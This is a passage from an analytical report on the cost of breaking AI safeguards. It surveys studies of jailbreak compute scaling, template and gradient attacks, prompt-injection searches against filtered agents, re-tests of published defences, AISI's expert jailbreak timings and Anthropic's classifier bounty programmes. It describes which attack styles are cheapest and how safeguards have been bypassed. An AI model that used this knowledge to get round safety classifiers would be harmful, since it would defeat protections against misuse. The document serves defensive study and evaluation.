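where k is a constant. With a slope of 1, an attacker has to double spending whenever the defender does. Every slope in the study was below 1, so for a model of a given size the attacker could keep the same success rate while spending grew more slowly than the defender's. Howe and colleagues draw the lines without printing their slopes, so take 0.5 as an invented example. If the defender doubles its training, the attacker needs 2^0.5 = 1.41 times as much computing. If the defender spends a hundred times as much, the attacker needs ten times as much.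 In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, these models were still in the phase where growth favours offence.

However, when the same amount of computing went into adversarial training, larger models took more computing to break. If this continues, attacking a large enough model will take more computing than defending it. Defenders would have to keep increasing model size to reach that point, because extra adversarial training on a model of fixed size raises the attacker's computing needs by a smaller proportion than the defender's.

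That is an extrapolation from classifiers much smaller than today's leading chatbots. Part of the shift also occurs because every attack has to query the model, and querying a larger model takes more computing. The defender also uses more computing with a larger model, both in the original training and to answer ordinary users' queries.

The plot also applies only when the defender has trained against the attack being used. Training against the gradient attack protected models from the weaker search attack. When the attacker put the added text near, but not at, the end of the input, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the text came at the start, models of every size remained vulnerable. The slopes were worse for the defender against unfamiliar attacks. However, Howe and colleagues point out that more efficient methods of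 adversarial training already exist and might improve the defender's slope.

A slope compares growth in computing, not the amounts used. The attacker's axis shows the computing for one input, while the defender trains once to protect every input. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the computing in a Pythia model's original training succeeded half the time. Adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training's computing, the same amount as ten such attacks, reduced that attack's success rate to below 10%.

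Even a slope below 1 can favour the defender if attackers need many separate breaks. If the slope is 0.5 and an attack takes a tenth as much computing as the training, one more unit of training adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 units to each attack. With more than twenty separate attacks, the attackers' total computing rises by more than the defender's. Howe and colleagues searched for a new string for every input, but an attacker who could reuse one string would avoid most of this extra computing.

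### The cheapest attack sets the price

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a gradient attack with two attacks that don't use gradients. They tested ten open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests from one benchmark, then repeated the comparison on 100 from another. The gradient attack optimised a string of tokens. The rewriting attack used a second language model to rephrase the request repeatedly, and the template attack placed the request inside ready-made text that disguised it. Each attack could use up to ten queries per request.

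They estimated the computing for one pass through a model as

FLOPs ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

and counted a gradient calculation as roughly two more passes. For each attack they added up the work done by the target, by any model that rewrote the request, and by a judge model that decided whether the reply was harmful. Their main measure is compute to 50% risk, the average computing per request by the time an attack has succeeded on half of the requests. The table gives it in trillions of FLOPs for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

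| Target's parameters | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Increase from smallest to largest | 20 times | 2.5 times | 2.8 times |

The gradient attack cost twenty times as much against the largest model as against the smallest. An attacker free to choose would use templates, which cost 2.8 times as much against the largest model as against the smallest, and a seventeenth as much as the gradient attack against the largest. After ten queries, templates had worked on 94% of requests to the largest model and 99% of requests to the smallest.

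The gap between 20 and 2.8 comes partly from counting the judge's computing. The judge had 8 billion parameters regardless of the target's size, and it read far more text than the target wrote. Against the smallest target, it must have done well over 90% of the template attack's computing. If a person had read the replies instead, the attack's computing would have grown at least fourteenfold, assuming replies of similar length, because the largest target has fourteen times as many parameters as the smallest. Increasing the target's size mostly increased the computing per attempt and did much less to increase refusals. The template attack uses the least computing with or without the judge.

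All three attacks take little computing time in any case. On a single graphics processor, a full run of the gradient attack over 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours, or at most three minutes per request. The other two attacks took half an hour to an hour, or at most 18 seconds per request.

Later training sometimes reduced the compute an attack needed. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested a model called Tulu 3 after each of three training stages. After the first, which trained it on example conversations, the template attack needed 52.4 trillion FLOPs to reach 50%, less than any other attack. It needed 40.9 trillion after the second stage, which used preferences between answers, and 25.7 trillion after the third, which rewarded correct answers. The last two stages improved the model in other ways but roughly halved the compute needed for this attack.

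Extra safety training on another model, Qwen3-4B, raised the compute needed for the template attack from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion FLOPs, but made the gradient attack much easier. The gradient attack had never reached 50% success against the ordinary version, but did so against the safety-trained one at 189 trillion FLOPs. This hardly helps an attacker, since the template attack needs only an eighth of that compute. The true minimum may be lower still, because none of the three attacks was adapted to a particular defence.

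*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compared four types of attack by the FLOPs they used and reached a similar ranking. Attacks that reworded prompts used compute more efficiently than those that relied on optimisation. In the paper's fitted curves, success rises quickly at first and then levels off, so an attacker gets most of the benefit from the first part of the budget.

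These results limit how far Howe and colleagues' slopes apply to chatbots. A spam filter can't be talked into playing a role, so a gradient attack may be close to the best available against it. An attacker can use role-play against a chatbot, so making gradient attacks take many times more compute might not make the chatbot any harder to break.

### When the attacker is a weaker model than the target

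Besides adding computing, an attacker can use a more capable model. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) studied this with more than 500 pairs of language models, in which one model tried to jailbreak the other as a human red-teamer would. The success rate followed an S-shaped curve as the gap in general capability between the two models changed. Attackers much more capable than their targets usually succeeded, and success fell steeply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Some early Llama models did not fit the curve.

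If attack success depends only on the capability gap between attacker and defender, equal progress by attacking and defending models leaves the success rate unchanged. Human red-teamers don't improve as fast as models, so the study forecasts that they will succeed less and less often as models overtake them. A developer would then learn less from each hour of human testing, even though the model had become harder for people to break.

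That forecast applies to attackers who have to outwit the target. Someone using a template needs hardly any ability, because the skill went into writing it. Templates were also the cheapest attack in Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and their developers can let them do so for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini against attacks. The study used no adversarial training for the tasks it tested. Across a variety of attacks, more reasoning made the models more robust, and in many cases the attack success rate fell towards zero. There were important exceptions, including settings where extra reasoning did not help.

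This defence doesn't require guessing the attack in advance, as Howe and colleagues' adversarial training did, to its disadvantage. But, as with screening, the defender pays for it on every query. Some of that spending may also improve answers for ordinary users, so counting all of it as security spending would overstate the cost of defence.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning also made smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, more robust as long as the reasoning stayed hidden. When attackers could access the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A longer chain of reasoning contains more text in which harmful content can appear. The same spending can therefore help or hurt a company, depending on whether users can see the reasoning. Anyone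 who downloads an open-weight model can read all of its reasoning.

The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on how the model was trained. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, and that differences in model size don't explain the pattern. Its hypothesis is that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble what the model met in training. If that is right, even light adversarial training, which uses attacked examples, would make each later unit of reasoning more effective. A company then couldn't simply replace adversarial training with longer reasoning, and studies that vary only one of the two would underestimate their combined effect.

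### How success grows with repeated attempts

The simplest way for an attacker to spend more is to repeat the request. A language model's output is partly random, so a request that fails once may succeed later. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of working, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 attempts and less than 1% after 500.

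A set of different requests behaves less simply, because some are much harder than others. The easy ones succeed early, and the average then depends on requests that the model almost never answers. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe the share of requests still unanswered after k attempts with two formulas:

plain requests: C × k^(−ν)

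requests with an added attack string: C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

C, ν and μ are constants that depend on the model, the requests and the attack. Under the first formula, failures fall slowly. If ν were 0.5, an attacker would need four times as many attempts to halve the remaining failures and a hundred times as many to cut them by nine tenths. In the second formula, the last factor eventually dominates, and each further halving takes the same number of additional attempts. Halder and colleagues attribute the difference to the hardest requests. Without an attack string, the model refuses some requests almost every time, but a strong string gives every request some minimum chance of success on each attempt. If that minimum were 1%, about 69 attempts would halve the failures.

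The fast decline appeared in a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters, while a stronger OpenAI model followed the slow formula even under attack. So a better-defended model may change how quickly the chance of success grows with more attempts, rather than only multiplying the number of attempts needed. This fits the capability-gap study, where the strength of the attack relative to the target also determined the outcome.

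*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both formulas. In a test set of a few hundred requests, the hardest request is eventually the only one that hasn't succeeded. Its chance of success per attempt is fixed, so the curve turns exponential at the end, even if a larger set would show no such turn. This could also explain why Halder and colleagues saw the turn in the weaker model, whose hardest request would succeed sooner.

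In Biroli's model, the difficulty of requests follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so the exponent ν rises slowly with the number of attempts. Biroli used up to 100 variations of each request to predict the success rate at 10,000. The evidence comes from five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the attacks added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires white-box access. The theory doesn't cover attackers who learn from one attempt to the next.

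Biroli's measurements also show that two models can be similarly hard to break on a typical request but differ greatly on harder ones. The noise was adjusted so that most of the models failed at roughly similar rates, and a typical request took about 21 attempts on Google's Gemma-2-9B and about 16 on Llama-3.1-8B. But difficulty varied much more between requests on Llama. For a request two standard deviations harder than average, roughly the hardest one in 44, the fitted values imply about 80 attempts on Gemma and nearly 700 on Llama. Llama is therefore the easier target for an attacker who would accept any harmful answer, but not for one who needs a particular hard request answered.

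Developers want to know these rates without running thousands of attempts on every request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* presents a method that used 100 samples to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The method assumes a constant exponent. If Biroli is right that the exponent rises, using the method to forecast success rates at much larger numbers of attempts would make a model look safer than it is.

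## How much skilled work it takes to break a published defence

Counts of computing and queries leave out the skilled work of deciding what to try. For academic defences, the best evidence about that work comes from re-tests, in which researchers try to break a batch of published defences. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested methods for detecting images altered to fool a model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined defences from one leading conference, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined defences from three. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested defences for language models.

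| Re-test | Authors | Defences tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 2 | 10 | Evaded all 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues | 3 | 9 | Broke 6 completely and 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 4 | 13 | Substantially weakened all 13 |
| Nasr and colleagues | 14, plus over 500 contestants | 12 | Bypassed all 12, most of them on over 90% of attempts |

Six people wrote the first three papers, which together broke or weakened 30 defences. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all four papers. The researchers were testing whether each defence worked, not measuring the labour needed to break it, so the number of authors is only a rough guide to that labour.

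### What the attackers had to do

The ten detection methods of 2017 came from seven papers, all published within about a year. According to *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017), Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten because the inventors had released no code.

The skilled part was deciding what the attack should optimise, because the obvious choice often made a defence look much stronger than it was. One detector caught 98.5% of attacks on images of handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner took the detector into account, every attack succeeded, with changes to the image only about 10% larger. Of the ten detection methods they tested against an attacker with full knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

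In 2018 Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences shared a weakness, which they named obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless as a guide, so attacks that followed it got stuck, but adversarial examples still existed. The team developed three techniques for getting around the problem. One of the seven defences resized and padded each image at random, and its inventors had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye's team found a workable version and cut the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The two defences that withstood the attacks were Madry and colleagues' adversarial training and a closely related method whose inventors had claimed much less.

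Defenders then improved their own testing. Tramèr and colleagues found that inventors had tested almost no defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. All 13 defences in the 2020 re-test still did much worse than their inventors had reported. Tramèr's team needed no new technical tools, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, guessed where the weakness was, tried an attack and revised it. No single strategy would have worked on all 13.

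One of these defences looked so sound that the team expected it to survive, but they then noticed that the inventors' test attack wasted effort fooling parts of the system that an attacker could ignore. Correcting the attack reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for another. A "broken" defence in this literature may therefore still stop some attacks, though far fewer than its inventors reported.

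### Why going second helps

A defender must commit to a defence before knowing what the attack will be, and the attacker can then study the finished defence and discard any number of failed ideas. According to Athalye and colleagues, the defender has to show that no attack works, while the attacker needs to find only one that does.

Carlini has argued that someone who has just spent six months building a defence has no incentive to try seriously to break it. Reviewers often lack the experience to notice a weak test, so a few bad defences get through by luck. The attacker is then sometimes the first person to test the defence properly, and attacking looks easy partly because the defender skipped that testing. The 2020 results suggest that skipped tests aren't the whole explanation, because most of those defenders had tried to attack their own work.

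A published defence also stays the same after someone breaks it, whereas a company can patch its product and make the attacker start again.

The re-testers disagree with advocates of cost imposition about what counts as a defence. Athalye and colleagues write that a defence that takes ten seconds to beat is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues likewise give their attackers ample computing power. They accept that a system can be secure because breaking it takes more computation than anyone has, but they don't count a system as secure in this way if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

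That rule is sensible for deciding whether a defence will reliably stop a determined attacker, but it discards the information needed to estimate an attack's cost. Altering a million images takes 12 days of machine time at one second each and 116 days at ten seconds each. The re-tests show that skilled people can beat most published defences, but they provide much less evidence of how much a weak defence raises the cost of an attack.

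### Which defences get re-tested

A high failure rate would mean little if researchers had tested only defences that looked fragile, but the earlier re-tests mostly avoided this problem. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers that proposed detectors. Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defence papers at the 2018 conference and tested the nine that claimed to resist white-box attacks without offering a proof. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to illustrate different ideas and say they didn't select them by result. The 2025 team also chose defences for variety.

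The defences these studies left out matter more. The 2018 re-test excluded two defences with mathematical guarantees. The 2025 team skipped designs in which an AI agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted material, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. Those designs suit only some tasks, but they could have lowered the failure rate. In 2020, Tramèr's team didn't test another defence because training one version would have taken about ten years of processor time and they couldn't get a trained copy.

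Publication adds a further bias. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAdvExBench* that academics don't usually regard breaking one defence as a research contribution. Attack papers therefore tend to report many breaks at once, and someone who spends a month failing to break a single defence has little to publish. But the lack of interest in single breaks also suggests that experts find most of them fairly easy.

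Most of the tested defences are also research prototypes, built by small teams on academic budgets. A company can combine several safeguards, watch for suspicious accounts and pay for long red-teaming, as Anthropic did for its classifiers. The attacks in the 2025 re-test beat the one proprietary filter included, Google's Model Armor, about as easily as the other defences. But that filter was tested alone, not as part of a monitored product, and the time experts have needed to break monitored products has varied widely.

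### Contestants against a search program

Nasr and colleagues, from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences, which included special instructions, extra training, filters and hidden checks. Most had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. The team used several kinds of automated attack and ran a public contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The more than 500 participants didn't know which defence, if any, they faced, but they beat every challenge.

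On 29 scenarios, the team compared the contestants with an automated search that used a language model to propose and refine attacks. For every scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours people because it sets the combined results of many contestants against a single run of the search. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

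The $20,000 in prize money is a poor measure of what the human work was worth. It comes to less than $40 per contestant, and most won nothing. Many may have taken part for fun or reputation, so an employer couldn't count on buying the same effort for that sum. The contest does show that a modest prize can attract several hundred people, a few of them highly skilled.

Once the researchers had built the search program, each further break took little effort. They used it for prompt injection attacks on simulated office tasks, such as handling messages and travel plans. The table shows its success rate against two models and the median number of queries per successful attack.

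| Added defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro: success | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting (instructions) | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (instructions) | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
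| Model Armor (filter) | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

The choice of model mattered at least as much as any defence added to it. For Gemini, the best of these defences, PIGuard, raised the median from 13 queries to 46. Switching to GPT-5 Mini with no added defence raised it to 58, with a similar success rate for the attacker. The PIGuard filter also cut the share of tasks Gemini completed when not under attack from 74% to 39%, while undefended GPT-5 Mini completed 72%.

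These figures leave out the cases where the search failed, so they understate the average effort. The team expects that running several searches in parallel on a larger budget would also beat GPT-5 Mini most of the time.

### Why language models need more human attackers

In image classification, a person writes an attack program once, and the program then finds worst-case inputs better than any human could. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this approach fails for language models. Text is made of separate units, so a program can't change a sentence slightly the way it can change a colour value, and gradients are a poor guide. The strongest attacks have often come from people working creatively and by trial and error.

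Defenders of language models lack a program that keeps producing strong attacks for adversarial training, so they mostly train against attacks they already know. There is no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, because almost any text might be an attack. Success is also hard to measure, since some judge models count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a useless one. Companies update closed models without notice, so nobody can repeat the experiment on the same system.

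Rando and colleagues also consider evidence against their own view. Newer models do seem harder to attack, and preventing a few kinds of answer may be easier than making a classifier label every image correctly. They reply that a model can improve against typical attacks while staying weak against the best ones, and that people can express the same harmful knowledge in many ways.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the following year, partly supports them. It found that most jailbreak methods still relied heavily on strategies devised by people. Those methods tend to recycle fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect, while the more automated ones need a lot of computing and incur high fees. The survey also found far fewer studies of defences than of attacks, partly because attacks are easier to devise.

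### Handing the work to AI agents

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Five years later, Carlini and colleagues tested that claim by asking AI agents to break published image defences, with access to the code. Their benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, contains 51 implementations of real defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeded if it cut a defence's accuracy to less than half its original level.

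| Model running the agent | Course defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 | 6 of 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 | 11 of 51 |

The course versions use ideas from the research literature, rewritten to be easy to analyse, so the gap comes largely from the messy code of the real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 real defences, and in 20 of them it never got the defence into a form it could attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one software library. Showing the agent a published attack on the same defence made little difference.

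Human experts also struggle to get published defences running. When Carlini and colleagues assembled the benchmark, they couldn't run most of the candidate defences after a few hours of manual work on each. Much of the work in breaking an academic defence is evidently software maintenance. Coding agents have become much better at this since early 2025, so the 2025 scores probably understate what current agents could do.

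Running the agents cost $0.51 per defence in model fees for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 for OpenAI's o1. Dividing by the success rate on real defences, as *TRACE* recommends, gives about $4 per break for Claude and about $64 for o1, which broke only three. These figures exclude the time experts spent designing the agent. That design mattered a great deal, because general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The figures also cover only the defences the agent could break, and an attacker who needed to break one of the other 45 would still have had to hire a person.

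By 2026 agents were also improving attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that developed attack algorithms, mostly by recombining ideas from existing ones, that outperformed more than 30 human-designed algorithms on open-weight models. Agents could now do part of the work that Tramèr's team thought would always need an expert, although they still drew on years of human research.

Defenders can use the same agents. Someone who has spent six months on a defence could run an automated attack on it for a few dollars before publishing, and *Claudini* argues that this should be the minimum test for any new defence. Testing this way would remove some of the advantage attackers get from moving second. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a hunt for software flaws, defenders do better when attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, which is more likely if both run the same agents.

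In the model, defenders fix whatever they find, but the agents in these two studies only attack. A defence that survives the agent may also have learned to resist only that agent, a risk Nasr and colleagues raise about automated tests in general. Their automated attacks sometimes earned high scores without achieving anything an attacker would want, so they checked every success by hand. Automated testing therefore still requires skilled people to judge which breaks are real and to repair the defence.

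## Expert hours needed to jailbreak deployed language models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has directly measured how hard commercial chatbots are to break, which can't be inferred from the poor record of research defences. Its red-teamers pose as attackers and record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak, by which AISI means one attack that works across a range of malicious requests.

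### Ten minutes against seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. In both tests an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended kinds of request. The first system took 10 minutes to break and the second over 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The two attacks worked about equally well. The figures cover the expert's time, not computing or fees, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. AISI scored the attacks by how often the model complied, but warns that compliance doesn't show whether an answer was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

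The two times cover different kinds of work. The expert broke the first system in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, but had to invent a new jailbreak for the second, which took 7 hours. Forcing attackers to do their own research is progress, but the comparison doesn't show that inventing a jailbreak became 40 times harder, because nobody timed how long a new one would have taken on the first system. If the second jailbreak leaked, the next attacker might need only minutes, until the company fixed the weakness.

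AISI also picked these two systems to illustrate progress, doesn't name them, and gives only one timing for each, which is too little to establish a trend. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies (2025) calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders improved. If the testers were better equipped for the second system than for the first, the factor of 40 understates how much the safeguards improved.

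AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. In the better-defended case, finding one took a specialist roughly one working day.

### Which systems and requests became harder to break

The improvement is concentrated in certain kinds of request and certain companies' models. Davies cites one model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Times for recent models also varied by company, from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. An attacker willing to use any capable model can pick the one that takes 30 minutes, so one company's spending on defenses can't make the attacker's task take longer than it would on the weakest adequate competitor's model.

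AISI attributes these differences mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defences and where it deploys them. Some safeguard classifiers cover only one category of misuse and leave the rest to the model's own refusals. Categories with few legitimate uses are also easier to defend, because blocking them inconveniences fewer people. Even within a well-defended category, AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Open-weight models have improved much less, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

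More capable models are not much harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with their resistance to attacks in a public contest it ran with Gray Swan, a red-teaming company. The R² was 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.31), so capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies acknowledges a slight positive trend, but it is far too weak to explain a fortyfold change between two systems six months apart. AISI adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the classifier guarding it has not improved to match.

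These results so far give little support to the capability-gap study's forecast that human red-teamers would succeed less often as models became more capable than them. The human attackers in the contest found models with higher GPQA scores only slightly harder to beat. GPQA is a narrow measure of capability, though, and a better one might show a stronger link between capability and robustness.

### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

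Anthropic has published the most detailed record of how much human effort one kind of safeguard has withstood. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original design, in which one classifier screens what users send and another screens what the model writes. In the first test, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found one. But this prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing to be practical.

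Anthropic then opened a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It estimates that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. On the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another's borderline, because that participant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and rework the jailbreak for some of the others. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

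Two features of the demonstration helped the attackers. They got immediate feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a deployed product, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and patched the weaknesses that attackers found.

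Cunningham and colleagues report four further rounds with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. The table shows the high-risk vulnerabilities that testers found, which are attacks that worked on more than five of the eight questions. "Universal" refers only to attacks that worked on all eight.

| Safeguards tested | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
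| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| One classifier reading input and output together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| Light classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average |
| Detector inside the model, then a stronger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

The last row is the system that Anthropic prepared for production in early 2026, which testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on. Attempts per high-risk vulnerability rose from about 53,000 for the oldest design to 198,000 for the newest, but the second figure is based on a single discovery. If the newest system were as easy to break as the oldest, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs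 together provide stronger evidence of improvement. Testers found 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on them, and would have found about 19 at the oldest design's rate.

The comparison is also less exact because, in the last two rounds, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize and gave participants practice questions with scoring guides. Those changes should have helped the attackers, so they probably don't explain the lower rate of discoveries.

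A successful jailbreak may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues took two attacks that had worked against the older design and used them on graduate-level science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. This difference suggests that a patient attacker could find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

### What "none found" establishes

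If successes come at random at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in N hours is e^(−rN). That chance is 5% when rN is about 3, so after N hours without a success, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/N. This limit is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of similar effort for the prototype, tested for 3,000 hours, and one per 580 hours for the 2026 system, tested for 1,736 hours. The public demonstration produced one in about 3,700 hours, which is consistent with the prototype's limit.

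The weak point in this calculation is the assumption of "similar effort". Most contestants are less skilled than AISI's red-teamers, who do this work full time, and however many hours they add may never equal one expert hour. The contestants had found no universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the prize programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. "None found" therefore describes what the contestants could do for the reward offered, and is little evidence of what a well-funded specialist team could do.

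The 1,736-hour total includes the time of everyone who failed, while the 30 hours to find a break is one successful person's own estimate. Anthropic estimated the total from activity logs in five-minute blocks, which probably misses time spent thinking away from the keyboard. The total is a better planning guide for an organisation hiring people of unknown ability, while one that already employs the right expert might need only about 30 hours. AISI's 7 hours is also a successful expert's time, so comparing it with Anthropic's thousands of hours may greatly exaggerate the difference between the two sets of safeguards.

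Human testing also leaves out automated attacks. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) describes one that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 for about $210. Those sums exclude months of development, and the attack ran on accounts exempt from bans.

### Cyber safeguards in 2026

In 2026 much of the published testing moved from biology to hacking, as models became good enough at hacking to worry their developers. AISI's red-teamers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak drew forbidden content on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks in which the model uses software tools, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated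 its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version, so the six-hour figure applies only to the system before those updates, and their effect is unknown.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with new classifiers for cyber misuse. Its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's own report on testing the model, includes interim findings from AISI. Within a few hours, AISI's red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it through a whole one.

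The time taken to break each model doesn't show that Fable 5 is several times harder to break than GPT-5.5. AISI warns against this kind of comparison because its testers had a short window and spent much of the effort adapting their methods to long tasks. Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Whether they did depends on whether answers to single questions count as a break.

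Other testers had less success, though most of them attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, fitted with nearly the same safeguards:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public prize contest with Gray Swan | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one simple task |
| Private contest on Fable 5 itself | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
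| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier attack, then about five more on another method | One software exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |

Anthropic cautions that contest participants couldn't automate their attacks through its API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the classifier blocked them. Its own automated attacker, which could go back, completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. Anthropic chose the tasks and says some were simple and had legitimate uses, so the 5% doesn't necessarily represent serious breaks.

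One outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and none got it to answer a harmful question asked on its own. AISI got answers to such questions within hours by developing its own jailbreak. The difference resembles the one between AISI's 10 minutes and 7 hours. Safeguards that stop every publicly known attack can still fail against an expert who develops a new one.

0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, also found that old attacks were ceasing to work on newer models. It counted 130 catalogued jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last count is probably too low, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished.

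### Disputes over what counts as a jailbreak

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. Separately, researchers at Amazon got around the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on the model on 12 June, three days after release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't verify users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Access returned on 1 July.

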